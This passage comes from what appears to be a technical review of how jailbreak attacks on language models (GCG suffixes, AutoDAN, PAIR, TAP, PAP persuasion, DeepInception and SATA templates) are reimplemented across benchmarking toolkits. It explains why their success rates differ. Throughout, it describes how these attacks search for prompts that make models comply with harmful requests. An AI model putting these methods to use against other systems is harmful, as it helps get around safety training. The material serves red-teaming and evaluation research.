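| Vicuna 7B | 36.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 23.9% | 58.8% |
| MPT 7B | 50.0% | 12.8% |

This evidence is unusually clean because only the suffixes change, not the requests or the scoring. The 82-point difference on Vicuna 13B is larger than most gaps toolkit developers worry about. It also shows how misleading a "GCG" label can be when a paper omits the source of its suffixes.

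The result for MPT 7B is the opposite. In an earlier version of the paper, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) explained that they lacked the computing power to raise GCG's score on this model with more optimization. Re-optimizing with too little compute can apparently be worse than copying a good suffix.

Ball and colleagues changed two things at once by fitting the new suffixes to both the model and the request. Liu and colleagues tested these separately. Their GCG suffixes for Vicuna 7B had an ASR of 97% on the requests and model they were made for. ASR was 31% on other requests to the same model, and 12% (Guanaco 7B) and 3% (Llama 2 7B) on the original requests to other models. Both kinds of reuse therefore greatly reduce ASR, at least for suffixes optimized on a single request.

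*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that some GCG suffixes generalize to unseen requests much better than others. According to *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, the best of 50 suffixes generated on Llama 2 worked on 92% of harmful requests. Two researchers running identical code can therefore report very different success rates if one generates a single suffix and the other picks the best of 50.

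Variation between runs may help explain why the original paper and HarmBench disagree. Zou and colleagues found that a shared suffix beat separate suffixes on Llama 2 7B, by 84% to 56%. Mazeika and colleagues found the reverse on their standard requests, with 20.0% for shared suffixes and 34.5% for separate ones. Testing one suffix on 100 requests gives a fairly precise estimate for that suffix, but little information about how well a suffix from another run would do. The original 84% could have come from an unusually successful run. Differences in the requests and the judge could also have contributed, and the published averages aren't enough to determine the cause.

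Saved suffixes can also become less effective over time. Chao and colleagues transferred suffixes from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 and got an attack success rate of 47%. After they released the suffixes, GCG's success rate on the GPT models dropped to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched them.

### AutoDAN

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, and a simple filter for improbable text can catch them. Liu and colleagues designed AutoDAN to produce fluent prompts. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak prompt, which a language model rewrites in different ways to create a population of prompts. AutoDAN then ranks them by the same kind of loss as GCG, the negative log probability of a reply that agrees to the request.

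The best prompts go straight into the next generation. The program picks parents for the rest at random, favoring those with a lower loss, and swaps sentences between them. A language model rewrites some of the offspring to add variety. The full version, AutoDAN-HGA, also scores individual words by how well the prompts containing them have done, and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with high-scoring words. The search ends when the target's reply contains no refusal phrase or the iterations run out. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the search took about 12 minutes per request on average, compared with 15 for GCG.

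Three papers tested AutoDAN and GCG side by side:

| Test | AutoDAN, Llama 2 7B | GCG, Llama 2 7B | AutoDAN, Vicuna 7B | Requests | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 61% | 45% | 98% | 520 from AdvBench | Refusal phrases |
| Zhou and colleagues | 51% | 46% | 100% | AdvBench | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 0.5% | 34.5% | 89.5% | 200 standard requests | HarmBench classifier |

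An ASR of 0.5% on 200 requests is a single success. The gap is even wider on Llama 2 13B, where AutoDAN scored 72% in EasyJailbreak and zero in HarmBench. The choice of toolkit also reverses the ranking on Llama 2 7B, where AutoDAN is the stronger attack in the first two tests but almost never succeeds in the third.

None of the three papers establishes the cause. The most promising explanation comes from Liu and colleagues, who report that the genetic search does poorly against Llama 2 with robust system prompts. They tested Llama 2 without one. That limitation would explain why AutoDAN fails only on the Llama 2 models in HarmBench and works on Vicuna. It would account for the whole gap only if HarmBench used such a system prompt and EasyJailbreak did not.

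The model that rewrites the prompts could also matter. HarmBench's stand-in for closed helper models, Mixtral 8x7B, might produce less useful variations. This is unlikely to be the main cause. Liu and colleagues removed parts of their attack one after another and measured the ASR on Llama 2 7B:

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 61% |
| Without the word-level search | 56% |
| Also without the language-model rewriter | 42% |
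| Also without the handwritten starting prompt | 27% |

Even the most stripped-down version did far better than 0.5%. But these tests had no system prompt, so a weak rewriter combined with a strong system prompt might still stop the search.

The judge is a less convincing explanation. HarmBench's classifier counted nearly 90% of AutoDAN's attempts on Vicuna 7B as successful, so it doesn't generally reject this attack's output. When Liu and colleagues rescored their Llama 2 results with a GPT model, the ASR also rose, from 61% to 66%.

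HarmBench's figure is close to what one would expect if the search had made no progress. The handwritten starting prompt scored 2% on Llama 2 in Liu and colleagues' tests, and HarmBench's collection of human-written jailbreaks scored 0.1%. Running both toolkits' code with and without the system prompt, and recording the loss at each iteration, would show whether the search stalls and under which conditions. Until then, HarmBench's AutoDAN result is poor evidence that Llama 2 resists genetic prompt search.

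### Older methods adapted to GCG's setup

HarmBench includes four other token-level methods: AutoPrompt, UAT (universal adversarial triggers), PEZ and GBDA. They are older than GCG or come from work with other goals, such as finding useful prompts or fooling text classifiers. Mazeika and colleagues marked all four as adapted with insights from GCG, following how Zou and colleagues had treated their own baselines.

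In their adapted form, these methods all optimize a suffix to a harmful request but search for its tokens differently. AutoPrompt picks one position per step and tries replacements only there. UAT updates each token once, using a linear estimate of the effect on the loss. PEZ optimizes continuous vectors and maps them to the nearest real tokens. GBDA optimizes a probability distribution over tokens, using a smooth approximation to random sampling that lets gradients pass through.

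Zou and colleagues gave AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA the same 20 tokens and 500 steps as GCG. For PEZ and GBDA they also optimized 16 sequences at once and kept the best. The table shows the ASR with a separate suffix for each request:

| Method | Llama 2 7B, Zou and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Mazeika and colleagues | Vicuna 7B, Zou and colleagues | Vicuna 7B, Mazeika and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
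| GCG | 56% | 34.5% | 99% | 90.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 45% | 17.0% | 95% | 75.5% |
| UAT | – | 3.0% | – | 19.5% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0.0% | 11% | 18.2% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0.0% | 4% | 16.3% |
| Plain request, no attack | – | 0.0% | – | 21.5% |

The last row shows that Vicuna 7B complied with 21.5% of HarmBench's standard requests without any attack, which is more than it did under UAT, PEZ or GBDA. The 18.2% for PEZ is therefore not evidence that its suffixes made this model more likely to comply.

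Adapting the methods makes sense for comparing search algorithms. If AutoPrompt and GCG use the same loss, suffix length and number of candidates, any real difference between them comes from how they choose swaps. The 11-point difference on Llama 2 in the original paper could be due to chance, since each method was tested on 100 requests, but the 17.5-point difference in HarmBench, on 200 requests, is well outside the margin of error.

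These numbers are less useful as a record of what the older methods can do. A low score for "PEZ" in HarmBench applies to PEZ's optimizer with a loss and an attack format borrowed from GCG. The adaptation probably helps, since the original methods weren't built to make a chatbot agree to harmful requests, but neither paper tests the unadapted versions. A later paper that copies these rows should call the methods adapted, as Mazeika and colleagues do. Comparisons among newer GCG variants have a similar weakness when researchers tune one variant more carefully than the rest.

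## Attacker models and tree search

PAIR and TAP use an attacker model and a judge model instead of gradients, so a toolkit has to reproduce both models, their instructions and settings, and the attack algorithm. Published success rates for PAIR on GPT-4 range from 20% in one toolkit to 64% in another.

### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. For each harmful request, the attack runs several separate conversations called streams. A stream repeats four steps:

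1. The attacker model gets the request, its instructions and a record of the stream's earlier attempts. It writes a short note on what to improve, then a new prompt.
2. The target model gets only the new prompt and replies.
3. The judge scores the reply from 1 to 10.
4. A score of 10 ends the search. After any lower score, the program adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker's record and starts the next round.

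The 2023 version ran 20 streams of three rounds each, or at most 60 target queries per request. Vicuna 13B was the attacker and GPT-4 was the judge. The streams were short because most jailbreaks appeared in the first or second round. In streams of more than 50 rounds, the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself.

Chao and colleagues also changed PAIR in a later revision of the paper. They switched the attacker to Mixtral 8x7B, raised the number of streams to 30 and used three sets of attacker instructions, based on role-play, logical appeal and authority. The ASR on GPT-4 was 62% on 50 AdvBench requests in the first version and 48% on JailbreakBench's 100 requests in the revision. The 62% is therefore the wrong reference for a reimplementation of the revised attack.

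### TAP

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR's loop into a tree. Three numbers set the size of the tree. The branching factor *b* is the number of revisions the attacker writes for each surviving prompt, the width *w* is the largest number of prompts that can survive a round, and the depth *d* is the maximum number of rounds. The original settings are *b* = 4, *w* = 10 and *d* = 10. A round has four steps, in this order:

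1. The attacker writes *b* revisions of each surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model deletes revisions that no longer ask for the same information as the original request.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If more than *w* prompts remain, the program keeps the *w* with the highest scores.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, meaning a search that keeps a limited number of the best candidates at each level. If *C<sub>t</sub>* is the set of new prompts in round *t* and *r*(*p*) is the score of the target's reply to prompt *p*, the survivors are

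$$S_{t+1}=\operatorname{Top}_w\{\,p\in C_t : p \text{ is on topic}\,\},\quad \text{ranked by } r(p)$$

PAIR is the special case with *b* = 1 and no pruning. The formula leaves out the stopping rule and the conversation history, and a programmer needs both.

Mehrotra and colleagues removed parts of TAP and tested each version on GPT-4 Turbo with 50 requests:

| Version | ASR | Average target queries |
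|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching, repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

Without off-topic pruning, the attack used more than twice as many queries. The 12-point drop in ASR could be due to chance on a test this small, but off-topic prompts could also plausibly have caused it by taking up the *w* places and pushing out useful ones.

The version without branching is harder to interpret, because its 48% success rate reflects harsh pruning as well as the loss of branching. It failed on 26 of the 50 requests. Even if those 26 accounted for every query in the test, they averaged at most 64 queries each, or fewer than two per repetition. Most of the chains must have stopped almost immediately, probably because a chain with a single prompt ends as soon as the evaluator marks that prompt off-topic.

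### Where the control flow can drift

In TAP, each branch has its own history, so two prompts in the same round can come from different conversations. A toolkit that keeps one history for the whole tree would give every branch the same context and probably produce less varied prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues saw a similar problem in PAIR, where all streams start from the same history and many of the first prompts followed nearly identical strategies.

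The order of pruning affects the number of queries and the success rate. If the off-topic check comes after the query, the target has to answer prompts that TAP would have deleted, and the search could end if a reply to one of them is misjudged as a jailbreak. If the check comes after the score-based pruning, off-topic prompts may already have displaced better ones. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that an off-topic prompt in the history makes the next prompt more likely to be off-topic.

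TAP breaks ties between scores arbitrarily. How ties are broken matters when a target refuses nearly everything, because many replies will get the lowest score. A sorting function that preserves the original order would then tend to keep revisions of the same few parents, whereas a random choice would spread the surviving prompts across the tree.

The TAP paper gives the attacker model a top-p of 0.1, which restricts each choice of token to the most probable candidates that together make up 10% of the probability, often a single token. Four revisions drawn from the same history would then be almost identical, which defeats the purpose of branching. The value may be a misprint, so a programmer should check it against the released code before copying it.

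A stopping rule can fail when a reimplementation changes the scoring scale. TAP stops at a score of 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, while EasyJailbreak's scoring component for PAIR and TAP uses 0 to 9. If a program used the 0 to 9 scale but kept the threshold of 10, no score would reach it and the search would always run to the end.

Parallel execution also changes when an attack can stop. TAP's pseudocode ends the search at the first success within a round, but a program that sends a whole round at once can stop only after making every query in it. PAIR averaged 11.9 queries on Vicuna, which would be impossible if all 20 streams sent their first prompt together and the program counted every query, because the minimum would be 20. This difference in stopping affects the reported query count more than the ASR.

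### The query budget

TAP expands at most *w* prompts per round and writes *b* revisions of each, so *d* rounds use at most

$$Q_{\max}=b\times w\times d$$

target queries. The original settings of (4, 10, 10) give 400. If a toolkit used (4, 5, 5) to save money, the bound would fall to 100, because halving both the width and the depth divides it by four.

The true maximum is a little lower because the tree starts from a single prompt. With the original settings, the first round has at most 4 queries, the second 16 and each later round 40, for a total of 340 over ten rounds. The paper's text describes at most *d* repetitions, but its formula for the maximum adds up *d* + 1 rounds, which gives 380. Careful programmers could therefore build trees of different depths.

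TAP's average number of queries is far below the bound because the attack stops at the first success and prunes many prompts before they reach the target. With the original settings, it averaged 22.5 queries on GPT-4 Turbo, 28.8 on GPT-4 and 116.2 on Claude 3 Opus. A smaller tree might barely change the average on an easy target. The effect of a smaller tree on the ASR depends on how many successes come late in the search, which the averages don't show.

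On Llama 2 7B, TAP succeeded on only 4% of requests but averaged 66.4 queries out of a possible 340. Early success can't have saved many queries, so pruning must have removed about four fifths of the possible queries. A more lenient off-topic evaluator could therefore increase the number of queries several times over without any change to *b*, *w* or *d*.

The count of target queries also excludes calls to the helper models. Every candidate needs a call to the attacker and an off-topic check, even if it never reaches the target. Two versions with the same number of target queries can therefore use very different total amounts of compute.

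Papers also differ in how they average query counts. Chao and colleagues reported an average of 16.6 queries for PAIR on GPT-4, but Mehrotra and colleagues reran it and got 39.6. Mehrotra and colleagues believe the original average covers only successful requests, while theirs includes failures. If 62% of requests succeeded and each failure used all 60 queries, the original average would be 0.62 × 16.6 + 0.38 × 60, or about 33, so the averaging rule would explain most of the difference.

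### Changing the attacker model

The revised PAIR paper compares three attacker models against the same target, Vicuna 13B, on 100 requests:

| Attacker model | ASR | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |

The first version of the paper includes a smaller test against PaLM 2, in which Vicuna reached 72% and GPT-3.5 reached 58%. GPT-3.5, the largest of the three attackers, did worst in both tests. Chao and colleagues suggest that its safety training makes it worse at writing attacks.

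Formatting may also contribute. With an open attacker model, the program can write the first characters of the output, which forces the model into the required structure. Chao and colleagues couldn't do this with GPT-3.5, so swapping models also changed how much control they had over the output.

The 10-point difference between Mixtral and Vicuna is weak evidence, because the paper also reports 93% for Mixtral attacking Vicuna in what appears to be the same setup that produced the 88%. The 19-point gap between Mixtral and GPT-3.5 is too large to dismiss as chance.

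The attacker model's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. When Chao and colleagues removed the worked examples from PAIR's instructions, the attack success rate fell from 93% to 76%. Mehrotra and colleagues simplified TAP's instructions in a similar way, and its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell only from 84% to 82%. However, the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 35.0. A toolkit that uses the simplified instructions could therefore nearly match TAP's success rate but need noticeably more queries.

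Sample code can also introduce such a change. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate PAIR in EasyJailbreak with GPT-4 as both attacker and judge. Anyone who copies the example replaces Vicuna with a model that has much stronger safety training and may refuse to write the prompts.

### Changing the judge inside the loop

Mehrotra and colleagues also ran TAP with different evaluators. Vicuna remained the attacker and GPT-4 scored the final results every time. The table shows the results on GPT-4 Turbo:

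| Evaluator during the search | ASR | Average target queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 22.5 |
| Llama Guard, no off-topic pruning | 26% | 78.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 4.4 |
| Refusal phrases, no off-topic pruning | 4% | 5.6 |

One sentence in the paper mistakenly says that changing the attacker caused the fall from 84% to 4%, when a different component was responsible.

GPT-3.5 scored replies as successful too readily, so the search typically ended after a handful of queries with a reply that GPT-4 then rejected. With Llama Guard, the search ran much longer and still found fewer jailbreaks. The missing off-topic check can't explain all of that shortfall, because TAP reached 72% without it when GPT-4 did the scoring. Llama Guard's yes-or-no output can't fully explain it either, because a GPT-4 evaluator restricted to two scores reached 86%. The most likely remaining explanation is that Llama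 Guard's criteria for an unsafe reply differ from GPT-4's criteria for a complete answer.

HarmBench replaced closed helper models with Mixtral 8x7B, which Mazeika and colleagues knew could weaken some attacks. Using Mixtral as the attacker probably doesn't handicap PAIR, since it did best in Chao and colleagues' comparison. Replacing the GPT-4 judge is riskier. Mehrotra and colleagues showed how much a weaker judge can weaken an attack, but they didn't test Mixtral in that role, so their figures don't measure the effect of HarmBench's substitution.

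### One judge for searching and scoring

The original PAIR and TAP experiments used GPT-4, with the same scoring instructions, to guide the search and to compute the final ASR. Apart from random variation in the judge's scores, any reply that ends the search then counts as a success, even if the judge is wrong. Let *q* be the share of requests on which the judge ends the search and *v* the share of those endings that are real successes. Then

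$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{shared judge}}=q,\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{accurate separate judge}}=qv$$

In the GPT-3.5 test, TAP had an ASR of 4% with GPT-4 as the final judge. The searches ended after an average of 4.4 queries, so GPT-3.5 had probably accepted a reply on most requests. If GPT-3.5 had also done the final scoring, the ASR might have been close to 100%. A lenient judge inside the search loop therefore raises the ASR if it also does the final scoring, but lowers it if a better judge does.

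A longer search makes such false positives more likely. Mehrotra and colleagues labeled the results of TAP and PAIR by hand, without knowing which attack had produced them:

| Target model | TAP, GPT-4 judge | TAP, human labels | PAIR, GPT-4 judge | PAIR, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 74% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 76% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% | 78% | 62% |
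| PaLM 2 | 98% | 70% | 86% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 42% | 24% | 22% |
| Mean of all nine targets | 78% | 66% | 58% | 53% |

On average, human labels lowered TAP's ASR by 12 points and PAIR's by 5. TAP remained the stronger attack, but its lead on GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 40 points to 18. Some of the change may come from the labeling guidelines, which differed from the judge's instructions. The judge also seems to have missed real successes, because people accepted more of PAIR's results on GPT-4 Turbo than the judge did, even though the paper gives the judge's false negative rate as 0%.

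HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) provides a validation classifier for use while developing or running an attack, and reserves a separate main classifier for the final score. It also sets aside 100 requests for tuning and 410 for testing. Separating the classifiers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. For example, using GPT-4 as the judge during the search and GPT-4 Turbo for the final score offers less protection than using two unrelated models.

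Toolkit developers who want to reproduce a published PAIR or TAP figure still have to use the shared judge, because it is part of the matched setting. They can then rescore the saved replies with a separate judge to estimate how much of the figure reflects real jailbreaks.

### PAIR on GPT-4 in five tests

Fang and colleagues reran PAIR under the original paper's settings for Jailbreak Foundry. The table compares their result with the other published figures for GPT-4:

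| Test | ASR | Requests | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues (original) | 62% | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 |
| Mehrotra and colleagues (rerun) | 60% | The same 50 | GPT-4 |
| Fang and colleagues (Jailbreak Foundry) | 64% | AdvBench | GPT-4 |
| Mazeika and colleagues (HarmBench) | 38.5% | 200 standard requests | HarmBench classifier |
| Zhou and colleagues (EasyJailbreak) | 20% | AdvBench | GPT-4 Turbo |

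The two reruns that stayed close to the original settings came within two percentage points of the original figure, a difference of at most one request out of 50. PAIR's result on GPT-4 therefore seems reproducible in the narrow sense that the same attack with the same kind of judge gives about the same number.

HarmBench's figure is 23.5 points below the original, more than the margin of error of about 15 points. The requests, the final judge and the judge inside the loop all changed. The limit on the target's replies also went from 150 tokens to 512. The published results don't show how much each change contributed, so the gap is weak evidence about HarmBench's code.

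EasyJailbreak's 20% is harder to explain because Zhou and colleagues used AdvBench, a GPT-4 Turbo judge and, by their account, the original paper's parameters. The final judge is unlikely to be the cause. In Mehrotra and colleagues' rerun, human labelers accepted 60% of PAIR's results on GPT-4, so most of the successes there were real. Zhou and colleagues' judge caught 94% of successful jailbreaks in a test on 400 labeled responses. Both teams also used the June 2023 release of GPT-4.

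Results on other targets narrow the possibilities a little further:

| Target model | Chao and colleagues | Mehrotra and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 94% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 56% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 60% | 20% |

EasyJailbreak's PAIR is much weaker than the original on the two GPT models but stronger on Llama 2. A bug that weakened the whole search should have lowered the Llama 2 result too, so the cause is more likely something that affects targets differently, such as their system prompts, or an interaction between the target and the helper models. Search logs could narrow down the cause. If the failed searches on GPT-4 ended after a few queries, the judge inside the loop was too lenient. If they used all 60 queries, the attacker's prompts were too weak or the judge was too strict to recognize a success.

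## Persuasion prompts and fixed templates

Published success rates for PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) on Llama 2 7B Chat include 92% and 2.7%. The lower figure comes from HarmBench, which ran a much smaller version of the attack. PAP depends on an attacker model's wording. Other attacks consist of little more than a fixed text, so small edits to that text can greatly affect their results.

### How PAP works

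*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques drawn from social science research, such as logical appeal, authority endorsement and misrepresentation. Each has a name, definition and example. A language model, the paraphraser, rewrites a harmful request using one technique at a time. Unlike PAIR's attacker model, the paraphraser doesn't receive the target's replies.

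Models with safety training often refuse to paraphrase harmful requests, so Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two paraphrasers from GPT-3.5. They trained the first on 120 rewrites of a single request, then used it to rewrite 42 new requests 20 times with each technique. They sent the resulting 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5 and trained the second paraphraser on 230 of the prompts that had worked.

The 92% comes from testing the second paraphraser on a different set of requests, 50 from AdvBench. For each request, the program tries one technique after another, each in a new conversation, until a GPT-4 judge gives a response the top harmfulness score of 5. A full pass through the 40 techniques counts as one trial, and the program runs up to ten trials, or 400 prompts, per request.

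| Target model | ASR, 3 trials (up to 120 prompts) | ASR, 10 trials (up to 400 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% |

The extra trials added 24 points on Llama 2 but only 4 on GPT-4. On two Claude models, PAP scored 0% after three trials.

The sampling step is hard to reproduce from the paper. Zeng and colleagues write that they generated the prompts with greedy sampling, which normally gives the same output for the same input. If so, the second trial would repeat the first. But they produced 20 variants per technique and gained successes from later trials, so something in the process must have varied. A programmer who sets the paraphraser's temperature to zero could send the same 40 prompts ten times.

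### HarmBench's version

Zeng and colleagues released their list of techniques but not the paraphraser. Mazeika and colleagues therefore prompted an ordinary model to do the rewriting, and kept only the five techniques that had worked best in the 33,600-prompt test. Their results tables call this version "PAP-top5". It scored 2.7% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 16.8% on GPT-4 over all of HarmBench's text requests. The targets were the same as in the original paper, including the June 2023 release of GPT-4, but almost everything else was different:

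| | Original PAP | HarmBench's PAP-top5 | Likely effect on the ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on successful prompts | Mixtral 8x7B, prompted for the task | Probably lower |
| Techniques | All 40 | The five that did best against GPT-3.5 | Fewer chances per request, but a better average prompt |
| Repeats | Up to 10 trials | One prompt per technique | Lower |
| Combining attempts | A request counts if any prompt works | Average over all prompts | Lower |
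| Judge | GPT-4 ends the search and sets the final score | Separate classifier, used only at the end | Uncertain |
| Requests | 50 from AdvBench | 400, some with a supporting text or about copyrighted material | Uncertain |

The judge's effect is uncertain. The original accepts only the top score, which is strict, but it allows up to 400 tries per request, which gives the judge many chances to produce a false positive.

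The mix of requests raised HarmBench's overall figures. On the 200 standard requests, which resemble AdvBench, PAP-top5 had an ASR of only 0.7% on Llama 2 and 10.8% on GPT-4. Requests with a supporting text had an ASR of 6.1% on Llama 2, which raised the overall figure for that model.

Mazeika and colleagues chose the top five techniques from results on GPT-3.5, and these may not be the best five for other targets, such as Llama 2. Even on GPT-3.5, the best technique depended on the request. Logical appeal did well on requests for unauthorized legal advice but less well on political campaigning.

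The averaging rule can explain only part of the gap. Five prompts for each of 200 requests make 1,000 prompts, so a 0.7% success rate is seven successes. Even if each was on a different request, the any-success rate would be only 3.5%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives at most 54%, far below 92%.

The number of prompts could explain much more. If each prompt independently had a 0.7% chance of success, trying 400 prompts per request would produce at least one success on 94% of requests. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a 0.7% success rate per prompt is still compatible with a very high success rate per request.

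HarmBench's results also suggest a problem with the rewriting itself. Averaged over the models tested, PAP-top5 scored 13.9% on standard requests, while the plain requests scored 23.9%. The difference was largest on models that rarely refuse. Zephyr 7B, whose developers hadn't trained it to avoid harmful output, had an ASR of 83.0% on plain requests and 31.1% on the persuasive versions. Many rewrites probably asked for something milder or slightly different, and the classifier rejected the answers because they didn't fulfill the original request. This is more likely than persuasion making Zephyr refuse so much more often.

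The original paraphraser may have had the same fault. One of Zeng and colleagues' example prompts asks only for a high-level explanation of the subject. They write that they assessed responses against the original request. But if their judge was never given that request, as Mazeika and colleagues report, it could not have detected a change in what was asked, and some of the successes counted in the 92% may be answers to easier questions.

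The practical reason to simplify was that the full attack could require 160,000 responses from each target model for HarmBench's 400 text requests, compared with 2,000 for PAP-top5. But the result measures the average strength of five prompted rewrites, so it is weak evidence of how well an attacker could do with hundreds of attempts. A paper that cites the 2.7% should keep the "top5" label and give the number of prompts.

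### PAP in later work

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion about PAP in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, where PAP and PAIR were among the most effective of the 37 jailbreaks tested. They used 313 requests, with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B as targets. Their version of PAP also instructs an attacker model to persuade the target.

Their results can't be compared directly with an ASR because StrongREJECT gives partial credit. Its judge decides whether the target refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

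$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores zero, and so does a compliant answer with no useful content.

The change of judge probably isn't the main reason for PAP's better ranking. Souly and colleagues compared judges' scores with human ratings on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, HarmBench's classifier overrated responses by 0.013 on average and StrongREJECT's rubric by 0.012. Both also ranked the jailbreaks much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.85. The test covered 17 jailbreaks, including translation attacks and templates from websites, so the two judges' scores could still differ more on persuasion prompts.

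The different targets and PAP settings could both have contributed. Whatever the cause, Souly and colleagues' result suggests that PAP can work well without a fine-tuned paraphraser. Zeng and colleagues had already written that prompting alone might be enough for anyone with access to a model without guardrails.

The documentation page for a newer toolkit's version, *PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts)*, describes an attacker model that learns the task from examples in its prompt, tries a selection of the 40 techniques, and stops when a judge confirms a jailbreak. This version restores the original stopping rule but not the fine-tuned paraphraser. The page also quotes the original 92% success rate, which users could easily mistake for the rate to expect from the toolkit's version. Conversely, it would be a mistake to attribute the 2.7% from HarmBench's reimplementation to the original attack.

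PAP isn't among the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt for Jailbreak Foundry or the 17 that Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested in *JailbreakRadar*, so neither comparison shows how well the full attack reproduces.

### When the wording is the attack

Some attacks use neither search nor an attacker model. *DeepInception* (2023) introduced a template that places the request inside a series of nested imagined scenes. The code only has to insert the request and send the result, so matching the original depends almost entirely on matching its text. Chu and colleagues set a common limit on the number of steps for each attack, but noted that attacks of this type have no steps to limit.

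Programmers may have good reasons to edit a template, such as shortening it to save tokens, rewording it to fit other prompts in the toolkit, or fixing an apparent mistake. But a sentence that seems redundant may be the one that keeps the target in the fictional setting or makes it give a detailed answer. Odd formatting can also have a purpose. One template contains an unfinished numbered list, and the empty items prompt the target to fill in a series of points. Someone tidying the text could easily delete these items, mistaking them for leftovers.

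Rewordings that mean the same to a person can have different effects on a model. Fang and colleagues traced individual runs of Past Tense, an attack that rephrases a request as a question about the past and retries until a rewording works. On one request, the original code succeeded with its first rewording. The reimplementation failed twice, then succeeded with a third rewording that meant nearly the same as the first two. This is a single case, and randomness in the target model's replies could have contributed to the difference.

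A reworded template may also work better than the original. In tests by Chu and colleagues, AIM, a role-play template that circulated widely online, had an ASR of 99% on Vicuna 7B and 0% on Llama 3 8B. They suspect that models with stronger safety training have learned to reject such static prompts. On such a model, an exact copy will correctly score zero. A paraphrase might score higher because the model hasn't learned to reject the new wording, but that score would measure a new template, not the original.

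Copying a template exactly takes almost no effort. A developer can import the text from the original repository and compare the two versions character by character with a program, without running a model. Checking a reimplementation of PAIR against the original, by contrast, takes many calls to attacker, target and judge models. Fang and colleagues instruct their planning agent to copy templates word for word, including those in a paper's appendices, because the logic of many attacks is in the prompts.

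Their version of DeepInception reproduces the original prompts and default settings, apart from two grammar corrections. It had an ASR of 42.0% on GPT-4, compared with 41.6% in the original paper. The gap is probably this small partly because of luck, as well as careful copying. It suggests that the corrections did little harm, but they could still have changed the outcome on individual requests without changing the average.

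### Reimplementations that beat the original

SATA combines a fixed template with a masking step that the template doesn't determine. It replaces the harmful words in a request with a mask, then gives the target model a simple task that leads it to work out the missing words. In SATA-MLM, the task is to complete a masked encyclopedia entry, while SATA-ELP uses a different task. A toolkit can copy both templates exactly and still get different results by masking different words.

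Fang and colleagues built both versions twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as a reference. All the results are for GPT-4o:

| Version | Published ASR | Rebuilt from the paper alone | Rebuilt with the original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |

The same system produced both builds of SATA-MLM, but their scores differ by almost 35 points, with the published figure between them. With the original code available, both versions scored higher than the paper reported, by 20.0 and 16.4 points. Chance would be unlikely to explain the 20-point gap even on a test of 50 requests, where the margin of error would be about 16 points.

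Fang and colleagues attribute the gains to stronger retries and to masking the main keyword more consistently. Both changes reduced invalid outputs and early refusals. This is plausible, but they didn't report a run with either change removed, so the contribution of each is unknown. Their workflow also checked low scores more closely than high ones. It sent an attack back for a deeper comparison with the original only if its ASR was more than 10 points below the published figure, so an attack that scored 20 points above that figure didn't trigger the check.

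Fang and colleagues kept ReNeLLM's prompts and scenario templates nearly word for word, but their version scored 72.4%, compared with the published 58.9%. Using the exact template text doesn't determine how a model rewrites each request, just as it doesn't determine the masking in SATA.

garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses, changes SATA in a different way. It keeps the paper's instruction template, but chooses the words to mask with NLTK, a conventional language-processing library, where the original used a GPT model. Its developers made the change for speed, and they also edited some of the test requests slightly. A simpler word picker might leave a harmful word visible and provoke a refusal, or hide so much that the target guesses the wrong subject. Either would probably lower the ASR. The developers state these changes in the documentation, so users at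 least know that a low score may not apply to the original attack.

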